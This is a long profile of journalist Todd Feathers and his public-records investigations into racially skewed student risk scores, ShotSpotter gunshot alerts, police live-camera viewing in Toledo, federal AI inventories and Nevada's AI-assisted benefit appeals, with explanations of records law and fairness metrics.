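# Todd Feathers: career and investigations of algorithms in schools, policing, government and health care

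## From local newspapers to national technology reporting

Todd Feathers is a journalist in New York who investigates the software that schools, police forces, government agencies and health companies use to monitor people and make decisions about them. He has freelanced for Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, and for other national outlets. He was an enterprise reporter at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology's effects on the public, and later a senior reporter at Gizmodo, a technology news site. By late October 2025 he was freelancing again. He has reported on universities and a state government whose software used race to predict which students would fail, the gunshot sensors and camera networks that police buy, and hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook.

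### Career

The start of his career is the hardest part to document, because the biographies his employers have published begin with his freelance work and neither names a local newspaper. The Markup says he freelanced for Vice, The Guardian and The Markup itself before it hired him, and highlights his work on racial bias in education software and on police surveillance tools. Going by these biographies, he wrote his articles for Vice's Motherboard as a freelancer and was never on Vice's staff. Gizmodo's *Todd Feathers* adds WIRED, Slate and The Wall Street Journal to his freelance clients.

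At The Markup he was an enterprise reporter, meaning that he developed original stories instead of covering each day's events. He wrote about Wisconsin's system for predicting dropouts and, with the health news site STAT, about telehealth companies that shared patients' data. He also covered subjects further from the algorithms he is known for. One article was about industry groups that, according to The Markup, were weakening privacy bills "one state at a time" with coordinated lobbying that overwhelmed scattered consumer groups and legislators. Others explained ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays, and examined how easily monitoring software could flag searches about abortion. He left in July 2023.

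Feathers next worked at Gizmodo, sometime between July 2023 and the autumn of 2025. His undated biography there lists him as a senior tech reporter but doesn't include the month he started.

That undated page still lists him as a member of staff, which appears to conflict with the evidence that he now works for himself. But author pages are poor evidence of current employment. The Markup's *Todd Feathers* still gives his title as "Enterprise Reporter", just above the sentence about his leaving. Later evidence suggests he is freelance. WIRED published his investigation of Alpha School, a private school network that relies heavily on teaching software, on 27 October 2025, according to terryu (2025), in *Five Stories Buried in WIRED’s Bombshell Alpha School Investigation*. FlowingData's *Over-optimized children's education for software metrics* (2025) covered it three days later. A WIRED byline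 alone wouldn't prove he is freelance, since staff reporters sometimes write for other publications, but by late October his profile on the social network Bluesky also described him that way. This is the best evidence available, but it is more than a year old, and he may have taken a post since.

### Beat and stated views

His two employers describe his beat differently. The Markup lists algorithmic decision-making and surveillance, with particular attention to children, people with disabilities and groups with little presence in Big Tech's boardrooms, while Gizmodo lists artificial intelligence, surveillance and privacy. Some of the difference is probably relabelling, since most editors a few years ago called a program that predicts dropouts an "algorithm" and many would now call it AI. The addition of privacy looks more like a real change, because the hospital and telehealth investigations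 were about where data went and involved no prediction or automated decision. Gizmodo presents those investigations and the ones on racially biased student scores as his main achievements, so it was promoting him largely on work he had done elsewhere.

Feathers's public record consists of reporting and explanatory articles, so his general views on AI are hard to determine. The nearest thing to advice is a guide headlined "How to Buy Ed Tech That Isn't Evil", which The Markup describes as four questions for parents and educators. The headline implies that schools will keep buying software and that some of it is acceptable, but editors usually write headlines, so even this is weak evidence of his own position.

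A project description on MuckRock, a nonprofit site where people file public-records requests and publish the results, is closer to a statement of purpose. The project concerns tax credits, which governments give to encourage things like research and historic preservation. A company may receive a credit larger than the tax it owes, and a charity may owe no tax, so recipients sell their credits, mostly to very large corporations. Many states keep the sales secret. *Todd’s Projects* describes the goals of the credits as valuable but objects that outsiders can't tell who ends up with the money or what they traded for it. It closes with "Let's find out." Feathers probably wrote those words, which also fit his reporting on software.

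### How public-records requests work

A public-records request is a formal demand, under a freedom-of-information law, that a public body release documents or data. In the United States, the federal Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies. Each state has its own law covering public bodies such as state universities, school districts and city police departments. These laws differ in their deadlines, fees and exemptions, and a few let officials refuse requests from people who live in other states, which the Supreme Court allowed in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). A reporter in New York who wants the same document from forty agencies around the country may have to follow many different sets of rules.

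The reporter describes the records, and the agency searches for them and reviews what it finds. It then releases them in full, releases them with parts blacked out, or refuses. If it refuses, the reporter can usually appeal and eventually sue.

These laws cover records that already exist. Officials generally don't have to answer questions or carry out new analyses, which seriously limits what requests can reveal about software. If a school district never ran a validation test, which checks a system's predictions against what later happened, no request will produce the results. A reply that the district has no such records is only weak evidence that it never ran the test, because someone may have searched carelessly.

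Feathers's other MuckRock project, *The Serve and Protection Racket*, examined civil asset forfeiture, the practice by which police take money or property that they suspect is linked to crime. The owner usually has to prove otherwise to get it back. If the owner fails, the police and prosecutors involved split the value with a state or federal general fund, so the agencies that decide what to seize also profit from seizing it. The project page lists 66 requests and six articles. The project covered Equitable Sharing, a federal programme under which local police work with the Department of Justice on seizures and take a share of the proceeds, even where state law would have let them keep less. It also covered Texas, where the state's rules are loose and Houston's police supplied detailed records.

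The project's main criticism was that agencies' policies and paperwork on seizures were inconsistent. This inconsistency makes it hard for a reporter to add up figures from many places, but it is also a finding, since an agency that cannot say what it took is hard to oversee. MuckRock gives no date for the series, so its place in his career is uncertain. The series is not about algorithms, but the method of asking many public bodies similar questions and comparing their answers works just as well for investigating software.

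### What agencies withhold, and why contracts matter

Most freedom-of-information laws let agencies withhold information that would invade someone's privacy or damage a police investigation. Many also protect internal advice and drafts. Privacy refusals can be quick. The US Postal Service's request log includes several requests from 1 December 2025 for a named person's change of address, all of which the agency denied in full within a day. It did the same with a request for records of dog attacks on a particular delivery route. The log gives no reasons. Few people would object to the address refusals, but the dog-attack refusal is harder to understand.

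Federal student-privacy law also restricts what a school can release about an identifiable student without consent. A reporter checking whether a risk score (a number or label that software gives a person to predict an outcome) treats groups differently therefore has to ask for totals, or for individual records with identities removed. Even then, an agency may refuse to release figures for a very small group on the grounds that readers could work out who is in it.

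Trade secrets are another obstacle. Much of the software that public bodies use comes from private vendors, and freedom-of-information laws generally don't let a reporter demand files from a vendor directly. Reporters can request the public body's own files, and the contract is often the best place to start. It can show what the agency paid and what it thought it was buying. It may also set out what data the agency hands over, whether the vendor promised any level of accuracy, and who has to test the product. If the contract has a confidentiality clause, the reporter can learn from it which documents the vendor will fight to withhold.

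Vendors argue that disclosure would reveal their methods to competitors. That is a fair argument for withholding source code or a detailed model design, but a much weaker one for withholding a price or a list of the personal details used in a score. Federal law has nevertheless become more favorable to vendors. Many courts used to ask whether releasing commercial information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which began with a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on food-stamp sales. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The ruling interprets the federal Freedom of Information Act, so states can apply a different standard under their own laws.

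One of the articles on Feathers's author page at The Markup concerns Rotterdam, where city officials accidentally sent reporters key information. According to its summary, most municipalities "are not so forthcoming".

### Algorithmic accountability reporting

Algorithmic accountability reporting is journalism that examines how an automated system works, whom it affects and who is responsible for it. The best-known early example is *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Angwin and Larson later helped found The Markup, the newsroom that Feathers joined.

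The ProPublica team used a public-records request to get the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The scores came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. To validate the scores independently, the reporters checked who faced new charges over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 percent of white defendants. These ratings were false alarms, meaning predictions of a bad outcome that did not happen.

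The vendor, then called Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both sides could be right, as a made-up example shows. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first and 200 in the second will reoffend. A program flags 500 people in the first group, 300 of them correctly, and 200 in the second, 120 of them correctly. A flag is therefore correct 60 percent of the time in either group. But the program wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who would not have reoffended, or 40 percent, and 80 of the 800 such people in the second, or 10 percent.

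A program can be equally accurate for everyone and still wrongly flag one group four times as often as another. A reporter has to say which measure is being used, and a vendor can't answer a complaint about one by citing the other. Neither measure shows what a judge or a teacher does after seeing a score, so someone has to ask the people who use the software and the people it rates.

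## Records on software that predicts which students will fail

By October 2020, while he was still freelancing, Feathers was asking public universities for records on Navigate, a program that academic advisers use to track students. More than 500 colleges and universities had it. The software, sold by the education research company EAB, gives each student a risk score, which advisers see as a high, moderate or low risk of dropping out. The Markup published his findings in March 2021.

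### The Navigate requests

Feathers wanted the number of students at each risk level, broken down by race, gender, major and grades. These totals would show whether the software rated some groups as high risk more often than others, without identifying individual students. He also wanted EAB's technical reports to each university, which would show what information about students the software used to calculate the score.

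In *EAB risk score reports (University Of Houston)*, Feathers (2020) asked the University of Houston for both kinds of records. The university twice replied with questions, including whether he wanted the percentage of men who were high risk or the percentage of high-risk students who were men. He asked for both percentages, which can be very different. The university then told him that the records involved another party's information, so it couldn't release them until the Texas attorney general had ruled, which could take 45 working days. EAB submitted a response. After the ruling, the university released what the attorney general had found to be public.

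Texas A&M University was quicker to respond to Feathers, who also asked it for any studies of how the scores performed for different groups. *Student Success Collaborative predictive model report (Texas A&M University)* (Feathers, 2020) shows that the university offered to process his request faster if he accepted redactions in advance. He declined but offered to discuss any specific passage, and he had documents by 4 December, less than a month after filing.

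Feathers attached a document from Houston to his later requests to prove that the software could easily produce such totals. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee released its figures after he did so in *UW Milwaukee EAB data request*. The University of Massachusetts Amherst also supplied tables, but left out every count of 20 or fewer to protect students' privacy. It didn't supply the technical reports, which EAB had asked it to withhold as trade secrets, according to the correspondence in *UMass EAB data request* (Feathers, 2020). That claim looks weak, because equivalent reports for Milwaukee and South Dakota State University became public, and they list the variables in each model without giving the formulas.

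### How EAB's models work

EAB builds a separate model for each university from the records of that university's past students. EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) for Milwaukee describes a model trained on students who enrolled between August 2006 and September 2018. In training, EAB finds which facts about those students, such as high-school grades, were associated with returning the next term or graduating before it. The model then gives each current student a success score between 0 and 1. If the scores are accurate, about seven in ten students with a score of 0.7 will return or graduate. EAB uses different formulas for students at five stages, from those who haven't enrolled yet to those with more than 120 credits.

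Feathers reported that other universities' models used from two to ten or more years of outcomes. The experts he consulted worried about this reliance on the past. If Black students at a university once left more often because they had less money or worse support, a model that includes race will count being Black as a sign of risk for new students.

The Milwaukee report lists race as a "high impact predictor", which EAB defines as one that accounts for more than 5 percent of the variation in scores among students at one stage. Such a predictor may matter moderately to many students or a great deal to a few, and doesn't necessarily dominate the score. At Milwaukee, race exceeded that threshold only for students who hadn't enrolled or had just arrived, and was a minor predictor for those who had earned some credits. In EAB's *Student Success Predictive Model Report* (2020) for South Dakota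 State, race is a minor predictor at every stage. EAB also warns that many of the variables overlap, that the list of high impact predictors can change from one version to the next, and that none of this shows what causes students to leave.

The pattern at Milwaukee occurs because the model has no college grades for new students and has to rely on other data. New students are also the most likely to be choosing a major, which is when a misleading score could do the most damage.

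The Milwaukee model was useful for finding students who would leave, but it was far from precise. According to EAB's figures, advisers who contacted the 25 percent of students with the lowest scores would reach 47 percent of those who later left. They would reach 35 percent if they used grades alone and 25 percent if they picked students at random. But about a quarter of all the students in EAB's test left, which implies that slightly more than half of the students on the advisers' list would have stayed anyway. EAB checked accuracy separately for transfer students and for students with different numbers of credits. Neither report gives accuracy by race.

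### Findings and replies

At the four universities that supplied totals, Navigate rated Black students high risk at two to four times the rate of White students, according to The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops "Race" from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation*. These figures don't include what later happened to the students, so they can't show how many ratings were wrong or whether they were wrong more often for Black students.

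A feature called Major Explorer made the disparity more serious by showing advisers how a student's risk might fall if the student changed majors. One predictor in the Milwaukee report is the average success of students in the same major, which suggests how the feature works. Faculty members told Feathers that the software encouraged them to steer high-risk students out of maths and science. Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who studies race and technology, said that advisers who already discouraged Black, Latino and Indigenous students from certain majors were now "armed with 'complex' math". The evidence for steering is testimony from faculty and experts, and it is weaker than the evidence for unequal labels.

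EAB and its customers each put some of the responsibility on the other. Ed Venit, an EAB executive, said that universities choose which variables to use and that the race option exists to expose disparities and push schools to act on them. Texas A&M, UMass Amherst and Milwaukee said they didn't know exactly how EAB's algorithms weighed race, according to The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021). Houston didn't respond on that point. Both accounts could be true, because EAB's reports name the variables without giving their weights. Still, administrators at several universities, including Texas A&M, hadn't known that the model used race. Advisers had even less chance of finding out, because the "influencers" the software shows for a student are only some of the predictors behind the score, according to EAB's *Understanding the Risk Score* (2018). Few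 advisers had any training in how to read the score.

After the article appeared, Texas A&M announced that it would stop showing the risk scores to advisers and asked EAB for new models that didn't use race. UMass Amherst seems to have hidden the scores from some staff, though one professor could still see them, and a university spokesperson wouldn't confirm any change. Houston changed nothing. EAB said that its customers disagreed about demographic data and that it was reviewing the subject with them.

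Removing race from a model's inputs may achieve less than expected. Iris Palmer, who studies these systems at the think tank New America, pointed out that a model can effectively reconstruct race from a combination of postcode, high school and family income. She saw some value in the predictions if schools trained their staff and the software explained each score, but she called that "a big if".

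The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law describes Feathers's research on Navigate as a collaboration with the institute and credits funding from "Pratt". In its two-sentence notice, the institute doesn't explain who did what.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

In April 2023 The Markup published *False Alarm*, Feathers's investigation of a system that a state government runs for its public schools. Unlike the Navigate records, the records for this investigation included evidence about outcomes, so he could go further.

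Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimates whether a middle-school student will finish high school on time. Twice a year, schools receive a list of their students with a colour beside each name, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Green means low risk, yellow moderate and red high. Students are labelled high risk if their predicted chance of graduating on time is below 78.5 percent. PBS Wisconsin, which interviewed Feathers, reported that the inputs include test scores, disciplinary records, family income and race. The system also uses attendance and gender.

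In *DEWS and CCREWS district data*, Feathers asked the state's Department of Public Instruction how many students of each race were at each risk level, in every district and every year from 2012 to 2021. He requested the same figures from a companion system that predicts readiness for college and work. The department released the data with groups smaller than 20 blacked out. Like the universities' records, the district counts can show only whether students of different races were labeled differently, not whether the predictions were wrong. For evidence of errors, *False Alarm* relied on the department's unpublished research and a validation test from March 2021.

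When DEWS predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, regardless of the student's race, according to *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023), a Markup newsletter by Feathers's editor. *False Alarm* reported that the system's false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for White students.

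### What the false-alarm figures mean

If nearly three quarters of the red labels are wrong, about 74 of every 100 students who receive one will graduate on time.

The threshold makes a result like this likely even if every probability is accurate, so the result alone doesn't show that the system is broken. A student with a 75 percent chance of graduating gets a red label. Among 100 such students, about 75 will graduate, and the reporter's method counts them all as errors. If the probabilities are accurate, the share of wrong labels equals the average predicted chance of graduating among students with red labels, which can be as high as 78.5 percent. A figure of nearly three quarters is close to that maximum, so either most of these students were just under the threshold or the model underestimated their chances.

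The threshold is therefore a choice about how many false alarms to accept. If Wisconsin had set it at 50 percent and the probabilities were accurate, fewer than half of the labels would be wrong, but schools would miss many more of the students who go on to drop out. Flagging so many students is defensible if a red label means "check on this student", but much harder to defend if a teacher reads it as "this student will fail".

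The gap between races probably uses a different measure. The wording in *False Alarm* could fit either the share of red labels that were wrong or the share of eventual graduates who had received one. If it were the first, red labels on Black students would have to be wrong far more often than those on White students. This would be odd for a model that takes race into account, and it would conflict with the claim that DEWS is wrong nearly three quarters of the time whatever a student's race. The second reading causes no such trouble, for the same reason that both sides could be right about COMPAS. These invented numbers fit it:

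| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 700 | 930 |
| Get a red label | 450 | 70 |
| Get a red label but graduate | 330 | 51 |
| Share of red labels that are wrong | 73% | 73% |
| Share of graduates who got a red label | 47% | 5% |

The gap in the last row is 42 points, even though a red label is equally likely to be wrong for both groups. The actual rates for each group may differ from these.

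The Department of Public Instruction replied that the reporters fundamentally misunderstood how DEWS works, but didn't explain what they had got wrong. It may have meant that a red label is meant to draw attention to a student, not to predict failure. That would be a reasonable point about the three-quarters figure, but it wouldn't address the racial gap, which the department's own research found.

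An independent study by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction* (2023), used nearly a decade of Wisconsin data and concluded that DEWS accurately sorts students by their risk of dropping out. This is consistent with the three-quarters figure, because students with red labels can be much more likely to drop out than students with green ones even when most red-labeled students still graduate.

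### Evidence of harm

Unequal labels and unequal errors don't prove that a system hurt anyone, because the harm depends on how schools use the scores. A false alarm may at worst waste a tutor's time if a red label leads to tutoring, but it could hurt the student if the label leads to lower expectations. AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* makes a similar point about colleges, where the same prediction could keep an applicant from being admitted if admissions staff used it.

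Perdomo and colleagues had the best evidence on whether DEWS helped students. Students just below the 78.5 percent line are almost identical to students just above it, but only those below get the red label. If the label brought effective help, those students should graduate more often. The researchers' estimates were compatible with either a single-digit percentage rise in graduation rates or no rise, so they do not show that DEWS failed. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far below the line, who may need help most.

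Some of the students Feathers interviewed disliked the system on principle. Mia Townsend, who helped start a Black student union at her high school near Milwaukee, said in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that such labels could "make people feel less than". This reaction is good evidence that students object to the state using their race in this way. But Townsend learned about DEWS from Feathers, so her reaction is weak evidence about what the labels did to students at school.

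The labels may pose a legal problem even without proof of injury. In the United States, a government that treats people differently by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts probably counts as compelling. But in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, lawyers at two advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the ACLU, argued to Tara García Mathewson that this justification fails if the labels don't prevent any dropouts.

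To avoid many of these problems, Perdomo and colleagues proposed using data on whole schools and districts instead of individual scores. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated that this data can direct help just as efficiently. The state could then send money or staff to a struggling school without putting a red mark beside any student's name. A ranking of schools would still follow race closely, but the state would use it to decide where to send help.

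For the main academic study of bias in college prediction, *Inside the Black Box* (2023), Gándara and colleagues built their own models instead of examining one that schools use. The journal *AERA Open* published the study in 2024. The models used national survey data to predict whether students who had attended a four-year university would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school, according to Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*. They wrongly predicted failure for about one in five Black and Hispanic students, compared with 12 percent of White students and 6 percent of Asian students, according to Education Week (2024). Common techniques for reducing bias didn't help much, partly because variables such as admission-test scores are closely linked to race. That finding supports Palmer's doubts about simply deleting race. The study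 didn't test Navigate, which uses each university's own records and predicts a different outcome.

Bias can also cause a model to miss students who need help, which a school could easily overlook if it worries only about false alarms. *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, a study of two models for community colleges, found that Black students at risk of failing could receive less help than White students at lower risk. The amount of bias also depended on how many students the researchers counted as at risk. In the model of degree completion, it was nearly four times as large with a cutoff at the lowest-scoring tenth of students as with a cutoff at the lowest half.

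### Advice to schools

The Markup published *How to Buy Ed Tech That Isn't Evil* in July 2023, the month Feathers left. Its starting point is that nobody has to certify that educational software works or keeps children's data safe before a school buys it. Feathers collected advice from educators, purchasing officers and parents, and organised it into four questions.

The first question is whether the school needs the product. Two school district administrators recommended keeping a detailed inventory of what teachers already use, which helps a district work out what its schools need. The second is whether the vendor will give a demonstration, ideally with students in the room. Anne-Marie Scott, who used to buy technology for universities, said that a student's presence changes how suppliers talk about their products. The third is what the reviews say, and Feathers points to two databases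 of evaluations by educators.

The last question is whether the vendor will strengthen its privacy terms. Large vendors rarely change a contract for one small district, so districts band together. Many belong to a consortium with a database of privacy agreements, and a district in Altoona, Wisconsin, uses it to show reluctant vendors that they have already accepted the same terms elsewhere. Parents can apply pressure too. In 2021 a campaign in Chicago got the school district to amend its contracts so that companies, including the College Board, couldn't prompt students to agree to extra data sharing.

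This advice is sensible for buying a maths tutor or a learning app, but less useful for the kind of software Feathers had spent years investigating. A demonstration of Navigate wouldn't necessarily have revealed that the model used race, and none of the four questions covers how often a system is wrong, or for whom. Palmer gave more relevant advice after the Navigate story, saying that universities should have looked for unequal effects on their own campuses before signing multi-year contracts.

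### Use in 2025 and 2026

Houston, one of the four universities, still has a contract with EAB for Navigate, the advising software. The agreement runs from November 2022 to November 2027, according to Starbridge, a company that compiles public-sector contracts. This doesn't show whether Houston's advisers still see risk scores or whether the model still uses race.

It is unclear whether Wisconsin still uses DEWS. In 2023 a spokesperson for the Department of Public Instruction told García Mathewson that the department was studying its early warning systems and considering changes, but gave no date for a decision. García Mathewson reported that the department had been hearing concerns about the systems "for some time".

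## Records on police and government systems

In 2021, while freelancing for Motherboard, Feathers investigated ShotSpotter, a company that sells gunshot detection to police. The company had not allowed any independent test of its algorithms, so he looked for evidence in criminal cases.

### ShotSpotter in court

ShotSpotter places microphones around a city. Its software filters out sounds that are probably fireworks or helicopters, and employees listen to the rest and decide whether they heard gunfire. The software estimates a sound's location from when it reached different microphones. Police usually get coordinates and a street address within a minute. This description comes from the company, and a Delaware Superior Court judge later repeated it in *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022).

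In *Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence From Gunshot-Detecting AI* (VICE, 2021), Feathers reported that ShotSpotter's analysts frequently modified alerts because police asked them to. He relied mainly on three cases.

In 2016, police in Rochester, New York, stopped the wrong car, shot the passenger, Silvon Simmons, and charged him with firing first. ShotSpotter's algorithms had attributed the sounds to a helicopter. After police contacted the company, an analyst found four gunshots, the number officers had fired. According to a lawsuit Simmons filed, the police then asked the company to look for more, and its expert witness, Paul Greene, found a fifth. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder. A judge overturned his conviction for possessing a gun, citing ShotSpotter's unreliability.

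In the second case, prosecutors charged Ernesto Godinez with shooting a federal agent in Chicago in 2018. ShotSpotter first detected two shots, both from an officer's gun, and Greene found five more after Chicago police asked him to search. An appeals court upheld Godinez's conviction in 2021. In the third case, the algorithms classified a sound from the night of a 2020 killing in Chicago as a firework, and an analyst changed it to a gunshot. The defendant, Michael Williams, asked the court to examine whether the method was scientifically valid. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence before the court could do so.

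Greene's testimony is the best evidence because he worked for the company and had no reason to exaggerate. He told the Godinez jury that police customers asked for extra searches on a "semi-regular basis". At Simmons's trial, he said that employees changing a classification when a customer told them to "happens all the time", although the company had sometimes refused.

The changes were not necessarily wrong, since an analyst who listens again may be correcting the software's mistake. But an analyst who knows what the police hope to find may be more likely to find it, and outsiders had no way to check. Three disputed prosecutions are also too few to tell how common the problem was in a city where ShotSpotter reported 94,313 gunfire incidents between January 2017 and June 2021, according to records Motherboard requested. The company said its analysts agreed with the software more than 90 percent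 of the time and that customers asked for a location check in "a tiny number of cases".

The system's accuracy was just as hard to establish. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group critical of ShotSpotter, found that 89 percent of Chicago alerts over 21 months led police to no evidence of a gun crime. ShotSpotter correctly objected that someone can fire a gun without leaving evidence for police to document. But the company's own accuracy figure was not much better supported. Greene had told a San Francisco court in 2017 that sales and marketing staff, not engineers, set its accuracy guarantee. ShotSpotter replied that the guarantee was separate from its actual accuracy rate, which it calculated from recorded detections.

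Motherboard also obtained data on where Chicago had put the sensors. Almost all were in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods, and the white areas in the north and northwest had none, although police data showed gun crime throughout the city. The data don't explain why the city chose those places. Gun crime can occur all over a city and still be much more common in some districts, so without shooting rates by district, it is hard to say how far the placement departed from need. Opponents argue that the burden is serious even if the placement matched need, because officers answering an alert expect to meet someone who has just fired a gun. End Police Surveillance's *The Burden on Communities of Color* describes this danger.

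### The defamation suit

ShotSpotter sued VICE for just over $300 million in October 2021. In its announcement, ShotSpotter (2021) accused VICE of deliberately misrepresenting court records and falsely claiming that the company had acted illegally. It challenged eleven statements in the article, one on a podcast and three tweets by Motherboard's editor-in-chief, Jason Koebler. The tweets went well beyond the article. In one, Koebler wrote that police were asking ShotSpotter to "fabricate gunshots from thin air".

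Judge Sheldon Rennie dismissed the suit on 30 June 2022. He applied a California law that protects fair and true reports of court proceedings, and found that Greene's testimony did describe a pattern of alterations, some at the request of police. He treated the tweets as opinion because Koebler had linked to the material behind them. He found the other statements substantially true, opinion or otherwise not defamatory. ShotSpotter also had to show that VICE knew its statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Rennie wrote that sloppy reporting "does not establish recklessness" and found that ShotSpotter had not met this requirement.

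The ruling therefore didn't establish that the article was accurate, and one of the article's most damaging claims turned out to be wrong. Feathers had reported that, months after the alert in the Williams case, an analyst moved its coordinates to a place near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. Rennie accepted this as substantially true. After the dismissal, VICE received further court documents and corrected the article. The coordinates had always pointed to the same intersection, and only the street address, about a mile away, had changed. VICE also clarified that although the original Simmons recording no longer existed, the jury had heard an edited copy.

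The correction doesn't affect Greene's testimony or the change from firework to gunshot, so SoundThinking, as ShotSpotter now calls itself, overstated its case when it said that VICE had "vindicated the truth at the heart of our complaint". But the correction does show that a reporter can repeat a court filing faithfully and still be wrong. The claim about the coordinates came from a motion by Williams's public defender, whose job was to argue for Williams.

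### Live cameras in Toledo

For a later investigation at Gizmodo, Feathers obtained a record of how police used Fusus, a platform that lets them watch live video from cameras belonging to businesses, landlords and other organisations. Owners buy a small box that connects their cameras to the system. A Fusus representative in Cleveland stressed that owners control the box's settings and can limit when police watch, Signal Cleveland reported.

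Toledo, Ohio, announced its Fusus system in June 2023. When local reporters asked about privacy, police lieutenant Jeffrey Thieman said, "We are not watching them on a regular basis." He said department policy barred officers from looking at "those business cameras" without an emergency or a call. He didn't mention housing, so the police could argue that the promise never covered it, but few listeners would have expected officers to watch homes more freely than shops.

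The following year, Feathers asked the Toledo police for the system's audit logs, which record each time an employee opens a camera feed. He attached another department's log as an example, much as he had done with the universities. *Fusus manuals, audit logs, and metadata* shows that the police released the logs but withheld the user manuals because of Fusus's confidentiality clauses. The police also said they received no automated AI alerts.

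In February 2025 Feathers published his analysis of the logs in Gizmodo as *‘Clearly Discrimination’*. It covered 1 January to 8 October 2024 and compared the Fusus cameras at 12 subsidised housing complexes with all the others in the city. Some figures in this table are calculated from the totals he reported.

| | The 12 complexes | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 275 | 439 |
| Hours of live viewing | 18,751 | about 9,500 |
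| Hours per camera | 68 | about 22 |
| Share of live viewing | 66% | 34% |
| Share of reported crime | 20% | 80% |

The complexes had 39 percent of the cameras, which explains some of the imbalance, but police also watched each of those cameras about three times as much as each camera elsewhere. Crime doesn't explain the gap. Feathers counted reports of certain offences, including homicides, robberies and car thefts, and found that only 20 percent were within half a mile of a complex. Even that radius probably took in many crimes with no connection to the housing. More than 80 percent of the city's public housing tenants and voucher recipients were not white, so the extra viewing fell mostly on people of colour.

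In one example, an officer streamed 150 hours of video over 11 days in September 2024 from four cameras at a set of playgrounds at the McClinton Nunn Homes. Police data for the whole month listed two crimes within half a mile, a burglary and a theft from a vehicle.

A police spokesperson, Prince Flores, replied that staff may leave feeds open for convenience and to avoid technical problems, so the logs can count hours when nobody is watching. This is plausible. The total also counts each camera's hours separately, so 18,751 hours over nine months means an average of slightly fewer than three housing feeds open at any moment, which one person could leave on a screen and ignore. But idle feeds don't explain why officers kept opening these cameras and not the others. Fusus doesn't record a reason for each viewing, so the logs can't show why they did. Flock, a company that sells licence-plate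 readers to many Ohio police forces, includes a field for the reason. Axon, which owns Fusus, didn't respond to Gizmodo.

Some tenants welcomed the cameras, while others said police were still slow to come when they called. Jim Gross, the housing authority's head of public safety, said he had joined Fusus so that officers could see what they were driving into. He couldn't say why they watched his cameras more than others. Tenants said nobody had told them about the system. When Gizmodo asked for the police policy on Fusus, it received one paragraph, which limited officers to using the system for "law enforcement purposes".

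### What federal agencies know about their AI

Federal agencies publish AI inventories, in which they list the AI systems they use or are acquiring and answer standard questions about each. Agencies began compiling the inventories in 2022. The 2024 inventories were the first in which they had to say whether they had source code and documentation for their models. Feathers analysed the answers in January 2025.

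Federal agencies listed 1,757 systems and judged 227 of them likely to affect people's rights or physical safety, according to Gizmodo's *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems*. For at least 25 of the 227, including algorithms that scan travellers' bodies for threats, the agency said no documentation existed on the data used to train and evaluate the system. For at least 105, the agency had no access to the source code. The Veterans Health Administration, which was acquiring a program to predict chronic disease, said it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records.

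The missing documentation is the more worrying finding. An agency can measure how often a system is wrong without seeing its code, but if it doesn't know whose records the system was trained on, it may not know which groups to test. Vendors proposed giving agencies scorecards that summarise a model's data and methods without revealing trade secrets. Cari Miller, who helped develop international standards for buying algorithms, called the scorecards "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point".

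The totals depend on the agencies' own answers, and agencies left the documentation question blank for 51 systems. If none of those had documentation either, the total without it would be 76, or a third of the high-risk systems instead of a ninth. The Justice, Education and Transportation departments hadn't yet published their inventories, and military and intelligence agencies didn't have to. Each agency also decided for itself which systems were high-risk. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in Washington Technology's *Agencies report over 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) that there was little information about how they did so. Agencies that kept poor records may also have given wrong answers unintentionally.

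The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's rules in 2025 but still required tests, impact assessments and other safeguards for "high-impact" uses by 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied. Some had, a few appeared to have missed the deadline, and others had reclassified some of their uses. An agency can have good reasons to reclassify a system, but this can remove the duty to test it without making it safer.

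### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In September 2024 Feathers reported that Nevada planned to use Google's AI in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system reads the hearing transcript and evidence, looks up state law and past cases, and recommends a decision, which a human referee reviews. Officials told him it could cut the time needed to write some decisions from several hours to five minutes.

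In Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services said the state would save that much time only if the review was "very cursory". Shah's colleague Elizabeth Carmona warned that a court hearing a further appeal can't replace the referee's view of the facts with its own, so if the AI invents a fact and the referee accepts it, the court may be unable to correct the error. These were predictions, as Nevada hadn't yet launched the system and Feathers had no decisions to examine.

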